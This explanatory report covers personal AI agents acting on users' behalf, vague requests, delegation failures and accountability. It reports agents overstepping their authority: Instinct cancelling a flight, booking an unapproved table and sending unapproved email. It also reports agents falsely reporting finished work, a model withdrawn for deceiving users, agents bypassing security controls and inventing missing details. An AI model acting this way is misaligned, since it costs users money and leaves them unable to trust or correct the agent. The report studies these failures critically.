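# Personal AI agents acting on a user's behalf: vague requests, limits of authority and accountability

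## What is a personal AI agent, and what does a user hand over to it?

A personal AI agent is software, built on a language model, that carries out tasks for one person using that person's accounts, data or money. A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to produce more text, and its most familiar use is in chatbots such as ChatGPT. Bhatia (2026), in *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, uses email to explain how an agent differs from a chatbot. A chatbot drafts the message, while an agent finds the information it needs, writes the message and sends it.

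People give agents errands in roughly the words they would use with a friend, such as "get me to Portland on Friday, cheap" or "get me in with a dermatologist soon". Providers, the companies that build or run agents, advertise their agents for this kind of work. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) says the agent can plan and book travel, and "find specialists and schedule appointments". Both errands are underspecified requests, meaning that they leave open details the agent must settle before it can act. Giving one to an agent is delegation, in which the user hands over the task and some discretion about how to do it.

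### How an agent works through an errand

A language model only produces text, so an agent also needs an ordinary program to carry out the actions the text calls for. The program gives the model the user's request, any information it has stored about the user, and a description of the available tools, such as a flight search, a calendar lookup or a web browser. The model then outputs either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a line in a fixed format that names a tool and its settings (for example, a flight search with an origin, destination and date). The program runs the call and adds the result to the model's input, and the model produces another call. This repeats until the model outputs a final message, the user steps in, or the program reaches a limit.

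Many websites offer no such tool, and there the agent uses the page much as a person would. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*, which announced the company's first browser agent in January 2025, describes a model that receives screenshots of the page and controls a mouse and keyboard. ChatGPT agent, which replaced Operator that July, could use several methods. In OpenAI's example, it fetches calendar entries through an API (an interface for programs), reads long documents in a text-only browser, and uses a visual browser for sites designed for people.

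Suppose a user in Boston sends the agent the Portland errand on a Wednesday. The user could mean Portland, Maine, about two hours away by bus, or Portland, Oregon, across the continent. The agent checks the user's calendar, finds a dinner on Friday evening at an Oregon address, and chooses Oregon. If the calendar had been empty, the agent would have had to ask or guess.

The model now plans to search fares, compare them, book one and put it in the calendar. That plan already involves a choice between a one-way and a return ticket, because "get me to Portland" does not mention coming back. A one-way ticket fits the words, but most people who fly out for a dinner also fly home.

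Next the agent opens a fare-search site, where the form has fields the user never thought about: departure airport (Boston, or Providence, which is an hour away and sometimes cheaper), cabin class and number of bags. The site will not search until every field has a value, so the agent fills them in or leaves the defaults.

Suppose the results are $118 for a 5:40 a.m. departure with one stop and no cabin bag, $164 for a nonstop at nine with the bag included, and $239 for the same nonstop with a right to cancel. Sorted by price, the early flight comes first. The agent opens it and finds a $50 bag fee on the next page, so the real price is $168 for a user with a bag and $118 for a user without one. Because the agent works in a loop, it can return to the list after finding the fee. Its decision depends on whether the model interprets "cheap" as the lowest price on the screen or as good value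 for someone who needs to be alert that evening.

At checkout, the agent has to pick a seat, decline insurance and charge a card. OpenAI trained its 2025 agent to ask permission before a purchase, so the user may get a confirmation, which is a pause to approve or refuse a specific action. The confirmation shows one flight and one price, but probably not Providence, the missing return leg or the nonstop that costs $46 more. The user specified a city, a day and a price preference, and the agent decided about ten other things.

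### The agents people use in late 2026

OpenAI's early agents did one short errand at a time. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026), automated tasks in the company's Atlas browser tended to stop after a few minutes. ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI released in July 2026, can spend hours on a project.

The larger change came on 29 September 2026 with OpenAI's *Introducing dots*. A dot is an always-on agent that can start work without a request. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each dot runs on the GPT-6 Astra model, works from a browser on its own cloud computer, and can reach over 4,000 apps through plugins. When the user is busy, the dot reads the connected apps with read-only tools and looks for ways to help. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) relays the case of an early tester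 who had forgotten to invoice a publication. His dot noticed, prepared the invoice, and sent it after he approved it.

Dots were first available on the more expensive plans. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI extended them to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide, and to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. The announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, gives household examples. A dot might notice that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, check the shop's price-match policy, and start a refund request once the user agrees.

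Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026, for adults in the United States only. People message it in its own app or in WhatsApp, and it runs on a virtual machine, a walled-off computer on Meta's servers that also holds the user's data (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). It can connect to and control a person's email, calendar and health information (Albergotti, 2026, *Meta launches Muse AI assistant*). It can also book travel, make payments and sell a car (Revell, 2026, *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails*). Muse draws up a plan and goes ahead once the user authorises it, while a second agent, Sentinel, checks for actions the user has not approved (Schenck, 2026, *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*).

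Instinct comes from a start-up of the same name, founded in 2025. It has no app, so the user texts, phones or emails it. It has its own phone number, email address and cloud computer. These details come from *个人Agent公司Instinct完成10亿美元C轮融资，估值100亿美元* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu based on an interview with the founder, Noah Shinn. Instinct can operate websites, read the verification codes they send, and pay with the user's bank card. Bhatia had it track fares, claim missing points from airlines and deal with customer support. In the same month, it sent an email that Bhatia had not yet approved.

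Unlike the other agents, OpenClaw can run without a company hosting it. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published it as free open-source software in November 2025 under an earlier name. People install it on a machine they control, connect it to a language model of their choice and talk to it through ordinary messaging apps. It can access any files, programs and logged-in accounts the user leaves open to it on that machine.

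Good usage figures are scarce, and Instinct's are the most informative. At the end of September 2026 its user base was growing by 10 to 11% a day, Huxiu reports, although newcomers still needed an invitation code. No product can keep doubling its users every week or so for long, and the growth rate alone doesn't show how many users there are. The spending figure is more useful. Purchases through Instinct were running at over $1 billion a year, or nearly $3 million a day, and about half of that was travel, so the Portland errand is a fair example of how people use these products. Investors valued the company at $10 billion on 28 September, four times the figure a month earlier, but this reflects their expectations and is only weak evidence of what users do.

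### What the user hands over

If a chatbot recommends a bad flight, nothing happens until the user books it, so the user is the last check on every mistake. An agent with a card and a login can book the flight itself, which removes that check unless somebody restores it. Providers treat access to information separately from the ability to act. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* distinguishes permission to read a connected account from permission to take an action in it, so a user could let an agent read a calendar to find a free afternoon without letting it move a meeting.

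What people hand over for errands like these includes:

- Credentials. In 2025 the user of ChatGPT agent took over the browser to type a password, and OpenAI said that it neither collected nor stored what the user typed. The newer cloud browser in ChatGPT Work also signs in without revealing the credentials to the model, according to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*. This protects the password. It does much less to protect the account, because after the login the agent is inside it.
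- Payment details. OpenAI's *ChatGPT* help index lists a wallet that stores a card and lets the user review and approve purchases, and a separate feature that connects US users' financial accounts so that ChatGPT can review balances and spending.
- The calendar, which told the agent which Portland the user meant. It also shows where the user will be on Friday night, and with whom.
- Messages. Bhatia connected Gmail so that Instinct could summarise the inbox each morning and help with replies. Disconnecting the account does not delete what Instinct has already stored; according to reports that Bhatia cites, the user has to request deletion separately.
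- Medical details. A clinic's booking form is likely to ask for a date of birth, an insurance number and a reason for the visit. An agent that fills it in needs all of them, and it may have to put the reason into words itself. "Rash" and "changing mole" can lead to very different waiting times.
- Discretion, which appears on no permissions screen. "Soon" might mean the first opening with any dermatologist in the city, or the first one with a doctor whom the user's insurance covers.

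A user can take back most of what they hand over, at least in part, by changing a password, cancelling a card or disconnecting an inbox. Discretion is harder to take back, because by the time the user sees how the agent used it, the agent has already acted. For example, it may have booked an appointment that the user must pay a fee to cancel.

### The parties to an errand

Four parties have a stake in an agent's errand. The user asks for the errand. The provider builds or runs the agent. The counterparty is the shop, airline, clinic or website that the agent deals with. A third party is anyone else the agent's actions affect, such as a colleague whose meeting the agent moves so that the user can catch a flight, or a friend whose private message is in the inbox the agent reads. The provider is easy to name for dots, Muse and Instinct. For OpenClaw, the role is split among the programmers who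 wrote the software, the company whose model it uses, and the user who runs it at home.

In law and economics, the person an agent acts for is called the principal, which here usually means the user. How far an agent can bind its principal depends on what lawyers call actual and apparent authority. The principal-agent problem arises because the agent knows more about what it did than the principal does, and may not share the principal's aims. In the Portland errand, the user gets a booking reference and a short summary, and has to rely on the agent's account for the rest, which may be false. OpenAI scrapped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). Dots use the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI describes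 as much better aligned. Software can keep a log of every step, which few human assistants do, but reading the log of a forty-step errand may take the user longer than booking the flight would have.

A human agent's aims can differ from the user's because the agent has a wage to earn and a life outside work. A language model's aims can differ too, even if it has no desires of its own. Its training may have rewarded finished errands more reliably than correct ones, and its provider has a business to run. Shinn estimates in Huxiu that an always-on agent needs 100 to 1,000 times the computing power of one that waits for questions, and somebody has to pay for that. Instinct charges its users nothing and plans to take a commission from merchants. Shinn rejects advertising, arguing that an agent funded by it would manipulate its users. Newsroom America reports that Meta also intends to fund Muse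 from a cut of transactions. A commission gives the provider a good reason to book the ticket, much less reason to find the cheapest one, and no reason to suggest that the user join the dinner by video.

When the agent books the wrong flight, people who ask whose fault it is may be asking about accountability, liability or moral responsibility. Whoever is accountable must explain the action, correct it and bear its consequences, whether or not the law requires it. Whoever is liable has a legal duty to bear a loss or pay compensation. Whoever is morally responsible can fairly be praised or blamed for what happened. These may fall on different parties. For example, a user may owe the airline for a ticket that nobody would blame her for buying, and a provider may explain the error and refund the fare without any legal duty to do so.

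## What goes wrong when people delegate to agents?

Much of the evidence on how delegation goes wrong comes from programmers, who were among the first to give agents long tasks and who complain about the results in public. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft and Georgia Tech collected 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. They searched the posts for delegation failures, meaning cases in which an agent carries out a task differently from how the user expected.

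This definition concerns the agent's conduct, whatever the result. An agent fails in this sense if it books a good flight to Portland after the user told it to ask first, but not if it searches properly and finds no cheap seats. The researchers also excluded general complaints, service outages and tasks that were too hard for the model.

### What users complain about

The researchers built their list of failures by reading posts until they had 15 failures from each community, 120 in all, and grouping them into categories. They then had GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model, search larger samples for anything the list had missed. This added six categories, for a total of 23, and the team named the result MANDATE. The same model then sorted the whole collection and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts, under 3% of all the posts.

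The table shows the categories that matter most for errands. The examples are invented.

| What the agent did | Share of the 6,623 failures | What it could look like on the Portland errand |
|---|---|---|
| Kept running without getting anywhere | 15.4% | Reloads the same fare page for an hour |
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% | Books a flight with a stop after the user asked for a nonstop |
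| Departed from an agreed plan | 11.5% | Shows the user the nine o'clock flight, then books the 5:40 |
| Gave a false report of its work | 10.3% | Reports that the flight is in the calendar when it isn't |
| Acted outside the task | 7.5% | Books a hotel as well |
| Took a consequential action without asking | 4.2% | Buys a non-refundable ticket that the user has not seen |
| Asked when it should have gone ahead | 1.2% | Asks whether it may open the airline's website |

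Almost a quarter of the failures are ignored instructions or abandoned plans. The user had already given an instruction or accepted a plan, so a vague request did not cause most of these failures, and a more detailed one might only have added more instructions for the agent to ignore. Other categories include using far more time or computing power than the task warranted (9.1%), stopping early (4.5%) and exposing private information (2.5%).

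Complaints about agents that took a consequential step without asking outnumber complaints about needless questions by more than three to one. This does not establish that agents ask too rarely, because people are more likely to post about a deleted folder than about a question that wasted a few seconds. Controlled tests of when agents ask are better evidence.

The mix of complaints changed over the 18 months. The group that includes ignored instructions and abandoned plans fell from 31% of failures to 21%, while the group that includes endless running, waste and stopping early grew by about 0.6 percentage points a month. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models became better at following instructions, so users gave them longer tasks, which offer more chances to get stuck. This is plausible, but the shares must add up to 100%, so growth in one group lowers the combined share of the others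 even if agents ignore instructions as often as before.

### Why the shares are not failure rates

Three of the eight communities are for users of particular coding tools, and the rest discuss agents or language models more generally. The researchers looked for communities about other uses, including administrative work, but the ones they found had fewer than 100 members each. The collection therefore has much more about coding mistakes, such as editing the wrong file, than about mistakes in everyday tasks, such as booking the wrong flight. It also ends before Meta released Muse or OpenAI released dots.

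People are more likely to post when something unusual or infuriating has happened. Using a model to sort the posts adds another source of error. Two researchers labelled 95 posts by hand to check the model's sorting. When the model reported a failure, it was right about 95% of the time, but it found only about two thirds of the failures that the researchers found. The model had already flagged most of the 95 posts, so it may have missed more than a third of the failures across the whole collection.

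To learn how common the failures were, the team surveyed 73 regular users of agents in July and August 2026. Nearly half worked in software engineering and a third in research, though 55% also used agents for administrative tasks. Each person first described, from memory, a time when an agent had let them down. They then read short scenarios, based on the Reddit posts, for five of the 23 categories. For each scenario, they reported whether it had happened to them and rated from 1 to 5 how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice.

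Only 36 of the 73 people recalled a specific delegation failure, and their answers covered just 14 of the categories. After reading the scenarios, people recognised failures they had not recalled. For example, 13 of the 16 people who read about excessive flattery or apology had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted.

The researchers compared these results using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order, −1 when they have opposite orders and around 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation was −0.06 between the failures people remembered and the failures they had experienced, and 0.03 between the Reddit shares and the failures they had experienced. MANDATE is therefore useful as a list of what can happen, but the order of the table above reflects complaints and is almost no guide to how often each failure occurs.

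The most common failures were social. Fifteen of 17 people had used an agent that agreed with them against the evidence, and 13 of 17 had used one that was overconfident. Eleven of 17 had watched an agent run on without progress. Only five of 17 had caught an agent bypassing a security control, and one of 14 had seen one expose private information. These numbers are rough because there were so few people per category. They also include only failures that someone noticed, and a bypassed control, unlike flattery, usually isn't visible on the screen.

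### Serious failures are harder to notice

Survey respondents generally expected the failures they rated as more serious to be harder to notice. Across the average ratings for the 23 categories of failure, the rank correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61. Bypassing security controls was rated most serious, at 4.24 out of 5, while needless asking scored 1.93, close to the bottom. People considered both false reports of work done and consequential actions taken without asking to be serious and hard to notice.

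If an agent wrongly reports that it has booked a dermatologist appointment, the user has no sign of the mistake until they arrive at the clinic. They notice an unnecessary question at once, and by then its harm is over.

I would not put too much weight on the exact figure.

People who had experienced a failure rated it 0.6 points less serious, and easier to notice, than people who had not experienced it but found it plausible. A category of failure that few people have experienced will therefore tend to seem more serious and harder to notice than it is, which could explain part of the correlation between the two ratings. The ratings are also guesses about scenarios, since nobody tested whether users would notice each failure in practice.

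Users who had experienced a failure mostly responded by rewriting their instructions or checking the agent's work by hand, while people who only imagined one were more likely to propose changing the agent's permissions. One participant, whose agent had changed more than it should have, now reads the list of changed lines before accepting any work and no longer trusts the agent's summary. Programmers have good tools for reviewing changes, but the nearest equivalent for an errand like booking a flight is to open the airline's website and read the booking, which uses up some of the time the agent saved. One Reddit user complained that supervising an agent took several times longer than doing the job alone.

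Research has not followed users' experience closely either. Mittal and colleagues searched for signs of an active research field on each failure, such as benchmarks, surveys and workshops. Failures that more people had experienced tended to have less developed fields. They found three papers on remedies for endless running, none of which studied an agent working for a user. Exposure of private information had a well-established field, which makes sense given how much harm a single leak can do.

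### Good work that the user did not approve

An agent can also do a task competently and leave the user wishing it had stopped first. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, call this delegation regret. They watched 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech use OpenClaw for five everyday tasks, in sessions of about 45 minutes. All the students had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or anything similar. The tasks used made-up documents and a test email account.

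After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5 on several measures. The averages for three of them were:

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
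| Find the final version of an assignment and check for missing material | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw wrote the email and sent it without showing it to the student, and all 20 students raised this in their written comments. Eighteen wanted a preview, though most of them thought the email itself was adequate or good.

However, the task was to write *and send* an email, so in one sense the students had authorised exactly what happened. One of them acknowledged this but still wanted a safeguard, because there might have been some context to add or leave out. The student had approved sending the professor an email, but not its contents. Similarly, in the dermatologist errand, "Get me in with a dermatologist soon" authorises a booking, but the user has not seen what the agent will type under "reason for visit".

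The researchers designed the assignment check as the task with the highest stakes, since a mistake could mean handing in the wrong file, yet the students were as relaxed about it as they were about finding a deadline. The agent only named a file, which the students could check before submitting anything. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that whether people demand approval probably depends on whether the action is irreversible and visible to someone else, and that high stakes alone are not enough. They acknowledge that the two tasks differ in too many ways to settle which property matters more.

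The comments suggest that people mind an unapproved action more than a wrong output, but the ratings are less clear because the email also had the lowest score for success. Some students may have disliked the text, or counted the sending as part of the failure. The schedule task separates the action from the output a little better. Eight students were surprised that OpenClaw had saved a file in their folder, although the schedule was useful. Even so, the group had little desire for the agent to ask first on that task, so a line mentioning the file might have been enough.

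Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so the email was always the first time the agent contacted anyone else, and some of the reaction could be just surprise. The study also tested only one agent, in a version that sent emails without a preview. An agent that asked for confirmation might have caused much less regret. When asked what safeguards they wanted, 15 of the 20 students chose better previews and 13 chose stronger confirmation prompts. None refused to use such an agent at all.

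### The Instinct incidents

A case similar to the email task has occurred outside the laboratory. In August 2026 Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, reported that Instinct had sent an email from her account without checking with her. The *Katie Jacobs Stanton* page of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, describes the email as innocuous, but Stanton disconnected her email because the incident had broken her trust. The database's *Instinct* page records a related complaint from Claire Vo, founder of an AI product business, that after she cut off Instinct's access to her Google account, it summarised emails it had kept.

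More expensive cases followed in September. Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) relays three:

- A user asked Instinct to look up the cancellation terms for a flight. Instinct cancelled the flight, before showing what that would cost.
- A man in Los Angeles faced a $200 charge after Instinct booked a restaurant table that he had not authorised. The article's headline calls this a no-show fee and its text calls it a cancellation fee.
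- Resy, a restaurant booking platform, temporarily suspended a user's account after Instinct flooded it with reservation attempts.

The first two cases rest on users' posts on X. Direct Message News relies on a Business Insider report for the suspension and cites The Atlantic for Instinct's wider record. A user's post is decent evidence that they lost a flight or $200, but weaker evidence of why. The full conversation would help a good deal in establishing the reason. "Can you cancel my Friday flight?" could be a question about the terms or an order to cancel, and a user who meant it as a question might sincerely remember having asked about the terms.

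The design of a website could also explain the cancelled flight. Some booking sites show the refund only after the customer has started to cancel, so an agent looking for the terms may have to go through most of the cancellation form, to a point where one more click would cancel the flight. A read-only connection would prevent this. PYMNTS's *Plaid Powers Instinct AI Assistant's Ability to Have Personalized Financial Conversations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Instinct began using the data company Plaid to provide read-only links to US users' financial accounts. But an airline login usually lets whoever holds it both read and cancel a booking.

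In MANDATE's terms, the flight was a consequential action taken without asking, and the restaurant table was an action outside the task. In the Resy case, the agent seems instead to have failed to stop when it should have. The case also shows that a counterparty can penalise the user for what the agent does. Resy deactivates accounts that break its terms, and it has a commercial reason to be strict. It reports that bookings by bots and unauthorised resellers end in no-shows four times as often as those by other customers. That figure does not separate personal agents, which usually book for someone who intends to eat, from resellers who book tables in bulk.

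Refund and card-dispute rules determine whether users can recover their money. A restaurant also takes a loss when it holds a table and no one comes.

Three cases cannot establish Direct Message News's claim that these failures are typical of the product. Other users describe the opposite experience. In Fintech Brain Food's *You know that thing we did?*, the writer asked Instinct to move "that thing we did" back 90 minutes, and it correctly took this to mean a family lunch it had booked a few days earlier. Instinct's users spend nearly $3 million a day, which would be roughly 9,000 purchases if the average purchase is $300. A few public complaints are consistent with a very low failure rate, but also with a much higher one if most affected users never posted about the problem or had not yet noticed it.

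## How does an agent turn a vague request into a specific action?

The Instinct user who lost a flight said they had only asked about the cancellation terms. An agent has to work out what a user wants done from a sentence or two, and the wording alone is rarely enough. People face the same problem with each other and mostly solve it without noticing.

### Why no request is complete

The philosopher Paul Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975) gives the standard account of how listeners work out what a speaker means. They assume that the speaker is cooperating, which for Grice means being truthful, relevant and clear, and giving as much information as the listener needs and no more. When the literal words don't meet these standards, the listener looks for a meaning that does. In Grice's example, a driver beside his stopped car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is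 a garage round the corner. The driver concludes that the garage is probably open and sells petrol, because otherwise the reply would be useless to him.

A user who writes "get me to Portland on Friday, cheap" doesn't say which state. On Grice's account, the omission is a clue, because a cooperative speaker leaves out what the listener can work out. The user probably thinks it is obvious which Portland they mean. It is obvious to a friend who has heard for weeks about a dinner there, but an agent connected this morning may know nothing about the dinner, and the user may not have considered that.

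Grice explains how a listener works out what a speaker had in mind, but an errand involves many details that the user never thought about. For example, a user who doesn't know about a $50 bag fee has no opinion about it.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies to AI what economists and lawyers have learned about gaps of this sort in contracts. It compares the reward function, the score that designers train a system to maximise, to a contract that does not specify what to do in every contingency. Contracts between people are usually incomplete, and maybe necessarily so, because nobody can foresee everything and writing down even the foreseeable cases takes too long. They work anyway because law and custom fill the gaps. A company that hires a travel assistant doesn't write into the contract that travellers need time to sleep, or that the assistant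 may not put a friend's ticket on the company card. The assistant and a judge would both know these things without reading them in the contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI that can connect an incomplete instruction to these outside norms as people do.

An errand is a very short contract, so the comparison applies to it too. Part of the problem has become easier since 2018, because language models learn many customs from their training text. Nobody has to tell a current agent that travellers need sleep, for example. But a human assistant can lose their job for ignoring such customs, and an agent has nothing comparable at stake.

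The two accounts suggest different standards for a good guess. The user knows whether they meant Oregon before the agent starts work, but they may have no view on whether a nonstop flight is worth $46 more until they see both prices.

### Where the missing details come from

The wording of the request specifies more than it seems to. "To Portland on Friday" is about arriving, but a fare-search form takes a departure date, so the results could include a late flight that leaves on Friday and lands on Saturday, which isn't what the user requested. In a message sent on a Wednesday, "Friday" means the day after tomorrow. If the user had written from Boston at nine on Thursday evening, it would almost certainly mean tomorrow, but on a cloud computer set to universal time it would already be Friday, and the agent might search for flights that Friday or the next one. "Cheap" is also weaker than "cheapest",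 which the user could have written to request the lowest fare at any inconvenience. An agent shouldn't rely much on that difference, though, because people don't choose their words so carefully in a text message.

Earlier conversations can supply details missing from a request. Instinct used them to move the right lunch when its user referred only to "that thing we did". If the user complained last month that a dawn flight had ruined a trip, the 5:40 departure is a poor choice when they ask for a "cheap" flight, even at $118. But the complaint may have been about that trip only. OpenAI addresses this problem in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. Under the latest version, models should not store a request made in one context as a lasting preference unless the user describes it as one, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*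 (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals.

Stored preferences can mislead in the same way, and the mistake is harder to spot because the stored version leaves out the context. Suppose the user's employer paid for their last five tickets, all refundable, and the agent's memory records only "prefers refundable fares". The agent might then buy the $239 refundable ticket, even though the user is paying for this one.

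How much weight an agent should give a stored fact depends on where the fact came from. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of people in Boston who ask to get to Portland mean the one in Maine, and the rest mean the one in Oregon. Suppose also that half the people going to Oregon have a Friday dinner at an Oregon address in their calendars, compared with one in 200 of those going to Maine. If the agent finds such an entry, the odds in favour of Oregon are 0.30 × 0.5 to 0.70 × 0.005, or about 43 to 1, and it can be 98% sure. Now suppose the user shares the calendar with a partner who often works in Oregon, and that one in ten people with such a shared calendar who are going to Maine would have the same entry. The odds fall to about 2 to 1, although the entry looks the same. A language model doesn't normally calculate these odds, but a good guess has to be close to them.

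When the agent knows nothing relevant about the user, it can assume the user wants what most people want, which for a trip to a dinner is a return fare. But it has to decide which people to count. Portland, Oregon, has about nine times as many people as Portland, Maine, and probably appears far more often in the text that models learn from, yet someone in Boston could easily mean Maine. The typical answer also repeatedly fails the same people. A passenger who uses a wheelchair may not manage a 35-minute connection, and someone moving to Portland for good doesn't want a return ticket.

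Finally, the website has usually filled in some default values. These may reflect what its customers tend to buy or what earns the site the most, and only the customers' habits help the agent guess what this user wants. If a form sets the return flight for seven days after departure and the agent doesn't change it, the agent will book a week in Oregon that the user may not have wanted.

These sources often conflict. KIberblick reports that under OpenAI's rules, a preference inferred from context must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. So if a user asks for a cheap fare, the agent can't choose a $239 one just because it remembers that the user likes refundable fares. Even under this rule, the agent still has to decide what "cheap" means, and the user's known preferences are a reasonable guide.

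The details also depend on one another. If the user has a bag, the fee makes the early flight more expensive than the more comfortable nonstop, so the agent no longer has to weigh price against comfort. Whether the user has a bag may depend on whether they are flying home the next morning or staying for a week. An agent that fills in the form one field at a time, in order, can miss these connections.

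### When the model makes a detail up

An agent can also make up missing details. If the user never gave a departure date, the model can invent one for the tool call, and the search will run as usual.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Ask*, studied how unclear instructions affect models that use tools. They examined instructions from real users, analysed the resulting errors, and built a test called Noisy ToolBench from imperfect instructions. They found that models "tend to arbitrarily generate the missed argument" (an argument is a setting in a tool call). They attribute this to how models learn. A language model is trained to predict the next piece of a text, and "departure date:" is usually followed by a date, so the model may fill one in even when the user hasn't given one.

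This is worse than an ordinary wrong guess because nothing marks it as a guess. A date the agent made up looks the same as one from the user's calendar, both in the tool call and later on the ticket.

The explanation from training is probably incomplete. Wang and colleagues also prompted models to ask the user whenever an unclear instruction got in their way, and the models did significantly better. This suggests that they could recognise many of the gaps but had been filling them anyway. Training that rewards finished errands could encourage this, since a model can finish an errand by inventing a missing date but not by leaving it blank.

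The paper first appeared in September 2024, so it covers models several generations older than those behind today's agents. It is good evidence that the tendency exists, but it doesn't show how common the tendency is now. The Instinct incidents are recent, but the public accounts don't show whether any of them began with an invented detail.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec applies to the GPT models, including the one that runs dots. Anthropic has a comparable document for its model, Claude. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home could choose a model from either company.

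OpenAI published the current Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company argues that models now take more consequential actions and so must do more than interpret the specific instructions they receive. In March, OpenAI had already said that an agent's job, when given an underspecified request, is to fill in the details itself while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

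In the new version, OpenAI also warns against going too far in inferring what a user wants. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the warning at length in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), which compares the old and new texts. OpenAI reasons that a model which follows instructions only literally fails in the cases the user did not anticipate, where help matters most. But a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the user's judgment with its own. For example, GPT can point out that a user may regret sending an angry email, but must not treat its forecast of regret as a decision the user has already made. On the Portland errand, the agent could mention that the $118 flight leaves at 5:40. If the user still chose that flight, the agent could not book the later one instead, even if it expected the user to be grateful.

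Anthropic's position on this point is close to OpenAI's. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) rejects both "naive instruction-following" and pleasing the user as definitions of helpfulness. Claude is meant to read a request neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, while someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want a different argument. If Claude notices other bugs while fixing the one a programmer asked about, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. Similarly, an agent booking travel would mention that the user has no hotel for Friday, but not book one.

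The companies differ more in method. OpenAI ranks each instruction. Nobody outside the company can override a root-level rule, a user can explicitly override a user-level rule, and context alone can override a guideline. Askell and colleagues generally prefer to cultivate good judgment and explain the reasons for any rules, keeping firm rules mainly for cases where errors would be severe. Mowshowitz thinks the October revision widened this contrast.

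The rule on side effects shows how the ranks work. A side effect is any change an action makes beyond the result the user asked for, such as moving a meeting to make room for a flight. OpenAI has lowered its principle on controlling and communicating side effects from root level to user level, although Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company also expanded the guidance. Mowshowitz regrets the change but passes on an assessment from Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already permit. A user-level rule is still a fairly strong protection, because only an explicit instruction overrides it. The agent may move the meeting if the user writes "move whatever you need to", but not merely because it infers from past behaviour that the user wouldn't mind.

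One rule about side effects is at root level, and it requires GPT to treat them as real unless someone explicitly says they aren't, even when the task looks like a test. Without this rule, an agent that mistook a live airline site for a practice copy could cancel a real booking. OpenAI also added a note that GPT should not get around a restriction by acting indirectly or handing the work to someone else, so an agent with a $200 limit should not ask a second agent to buy the $239 ticket.

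Anthropic's nearest equivalent is to ask Claude not to take high-stakes actions on its own initiative if the people it works for have prohibited them or would prohibit them if asked. Unlike an explicit list, this covers limits that nobody thought to state, but it relies on the model to predict correctly what those people would say.

Both methods leave a fair amount undecided in ordinary errands. In one of OpenAI's examples, which KIberblick describes, an agent pays bills automatically but checks with the user when a payee's bank details have changed. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and teach little about hard cases, and this example seems to be one of them. Changed bank details are a familiar sign of fraud, so almost anyone would check. An agent deciding whether to spend $46 on a nonstop flight has no similarly clear sign to go by.

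In another example, a user has told the model that she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this when it drafts a message to her colleagues. In the dermatologist errand, the agent could reasonably include her pregnancy on the clinic's form, because pregnancy rules out some skin medicines, but not in a note asking a colleague to swap shifts for the day of the appointment. The user said only "get me in with a dermatologist soon", so the agent has to judge which details to share with whom.

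These documents describe goals that an agent may not meet. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Askell and colleagues make a similar admission about Claude.

### Literal obedience or inferred intent

Some of the failures in the previous section make literal obedience look attractive. Askell and colleagues mostly favour judgment, but they say that clear rules are predictable, make violations easier to identify, and are harder to manipulate a model into breaking. Literal obedience would have similar benefits. A user could check the receipt against the request, and would learn over time to write "nonstop" when it mattered.

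An action can satisfy every word of a request and still not be what the user wanted. If someone in Boston asks for the cheapest way to get to Portland on Friday, the literal answer is very likely the bus to Maine, even if they meant Oregon. The previous version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files, which also satisfies the literal request.

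Literal obedience is also less predictable than it sounds. The form still has a field for the departure airport, which the request doesn't mention, so the agent must choose one on a basis the user can't see. The agent could be perfectly predictable by refusing to act until the user had specified everything, but then the user would be filling in the form themselves.

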